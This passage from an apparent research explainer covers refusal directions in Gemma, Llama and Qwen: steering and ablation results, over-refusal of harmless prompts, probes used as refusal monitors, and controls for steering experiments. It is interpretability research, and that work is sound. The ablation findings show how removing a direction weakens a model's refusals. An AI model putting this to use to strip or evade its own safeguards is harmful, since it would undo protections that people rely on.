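The researchers then steered Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B along every direction, using 200 test prompts, 50 from each of the four groups. The prompts were chosen so that, without steering, the models refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. At the steering strengths used for the main results, ten of the 11 directions raised refusal rates to at least 85% for both harmful and harmless prompts in all three models, and most reached nearly 100%. The direction for incomplete requests did the same in Gemma but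 reached only 65% and 70% in Llama. In Qwen, the rates were 50% and 47%, about the same as without steering.

This agreement is partly due to the strength of the steering, since any two directions look alike once the model refuses almost everything. At a lower strength, Gemma's results vary more. The direction for questions that treat the model as human gave refusal rates of 95% on harmful prompts and 38% on harmless ones, while the one from XSTest gave 95% and 65%. The exact values may be unreliable, because steering at a still lower strength in the same results gave over-refusal rates of 20 to 29%, below the 50% that the unsteered model should have had. Still, the directions seem to differ in how quickly they increase refusals of harmless prompts.

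The additive model could explain why different directions have similar effects. Suppose every kind of refusal adds the same vector v, and each category also adds its own topic vector. If the topic vectors are perpendicular to v and to one another, and are as long as v, any two categories' directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Adding either direction adds v, so both induce refusals. Directions for categories that also share a harm vector would be more similar, as those for the safety categories were.

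The paper gives a related explanation based on a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents an activation using a few features from a large learned set. In one layer of Gemma, any two categories shared 767 to 977 of their 1,000 features most associated with refusal. The paper describes these as a shared core, with other features specific to a subject or style.

A low cosine similarity alone doesn't show that two mechanisms are separate. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can control refusal, and concluded that nonlinear effects also have to be considered before calling two mechanisms distinct.

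Removing a direction had less uniform effects than adding one. After the safety direction was removed, the models still refused roughly 30 to 50% of requests in the four non-safety categories. Some refusals therefore depend on something besides that direction, even though adding it is enough to induce refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* presents its interventions as tests of whether directions are relevant to refusal, and doesn't claim that they establish the causal mechanism.

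The directions had a clearer effect on how the models refused. Asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered along the direction for questions that treat the model as human replied that it was an AI and couldn't steal. Steering along a general safety direction produced a reply that stealing is illegal and immoral. The direction for incomplete requests led to replies that the model didn't understand and needed more context. There is only one example for each direction, so the examples show differences in style but not how often those differences occur.

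### Why the effect is a poor guide to the probe's name

If we named these directions by their steering effects when added to the model, we would call nearly all of them "the refusal direction". But if we used them as probes to score prompts, they would rank the prompts differently, because each gives weight to the subject of its own training prompts.

A direction can reliably induce refusals and still detect them poorly. Suppose the direction is v + t, where v is a refusal vector of length 1 and t is a perpendicular topic vector of length 3. Adding it to the model's activations on a request for a beach description adds v, so the model may refuse. When the same direction is used as a probe, a shift of v alone scores 1 and a shift of t alone scores 9. An answered prompt on the sensitive topic therefore scores far above a refused prompt on another subject.

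The steering results also don't apply to every probe trained on refusals. In a separate check on Gemma, the direction from harmless prompts the model answered to harmless prompts it refused had a cosine similarity of only about 0.10 with the usual refusal direction. A probe for over-refusals therefore needs its own steering test, since successful steering with the usual direction is weak evidence that steering with the over-refusal direction would work.

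Steering can support a narrower description, such as "a direction that increases refusals in Llama 3 when added at layer 11". Calling the probe a detector of the refusal decision also requires its scores to track whether the model refuses without steering, including on the mismatch groups. A probe that passes that test can be a useful monitor even if steering along its direction does nothing, since a monitor only needs to predict the response.

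### Controls for a steering experiment

An intervention may not fully change the signal it targets, or it may change other things as well. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) calls the first problem incompleteness and the second a lack of selectivity. Selectivity is harder to achieve here, because the direction usually used for the intervention mixes harm, topic and refusal.

Any large enough addition to the activations can disrupt a model, so the experiment should also add random directions of the same length at the same tokens and layer. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* built comparison directions from randomly chosen autoencoder features and found that their effects were much weaker and didn't grow steadily with strength.

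Random directions are a weak control because, in 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random direction and any fixed one is typically only about 0.016 in magnitude. A stronger control is the direction from answered prompts on ordinary subjects to answered prompts on sensitive ones. If this direction causes as many refusals as the supposed refusal direction, topic could explain the effect. The harm direction, computed from pairs in which the model answers both prompts, provides the same check for harm.

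The researcher should report how many responses changed in each of the four groups, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in a pooled rate. If Qwen still refuses 50% of harmful prompts after steering, steering may have changed nothing, or it may have turned 20 answers into refusals and 20 refusals into answers. When steering towards refusal, only the two complied groups can show an increase in refusals, because the model already refuses the prompts in the other two.

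The groups can respond very differently to steering. When the researchers steered Llama with autoencoder features for assistance with crimes, it refused 98% of harmless prompts but only 59% of harmful ones. If they had tested only harmless requests, those features would have seemed to induce refusal almost perfectly. The two mismatch groups also matter because over-refusals may have their own directions, as Maskey and colleagues argue.

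Steering that damages a model's understanding can look like a change of decision. Many labelling schemes count a reply that the request makes no sense as a refusal, but the added vector could have garbled the request. A judge that looks only for refusals can make the opposite error and count rambling text as compliance. Such a judge would have made this error with many of the steered Llama responses in Zhong and Li's persona experiment.

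No single measure of coherence is enough. Arditi and colleagues used several and considered each flawed. After they removed their direction, the largest model in each of five families performed about as well as before on tests of knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic, but lost 1.0 to 3.5 points on TruthfulQA, a test built around common falsehoods. They note that TruthfulQA's subjects, including misinformation and stereotypes, are close to those that models refuse to discuss. General ability tests could miss such a side effect, so a researcher should also test ordinary questions on the sensitive topics and read a sample of responses from every group at each strength.
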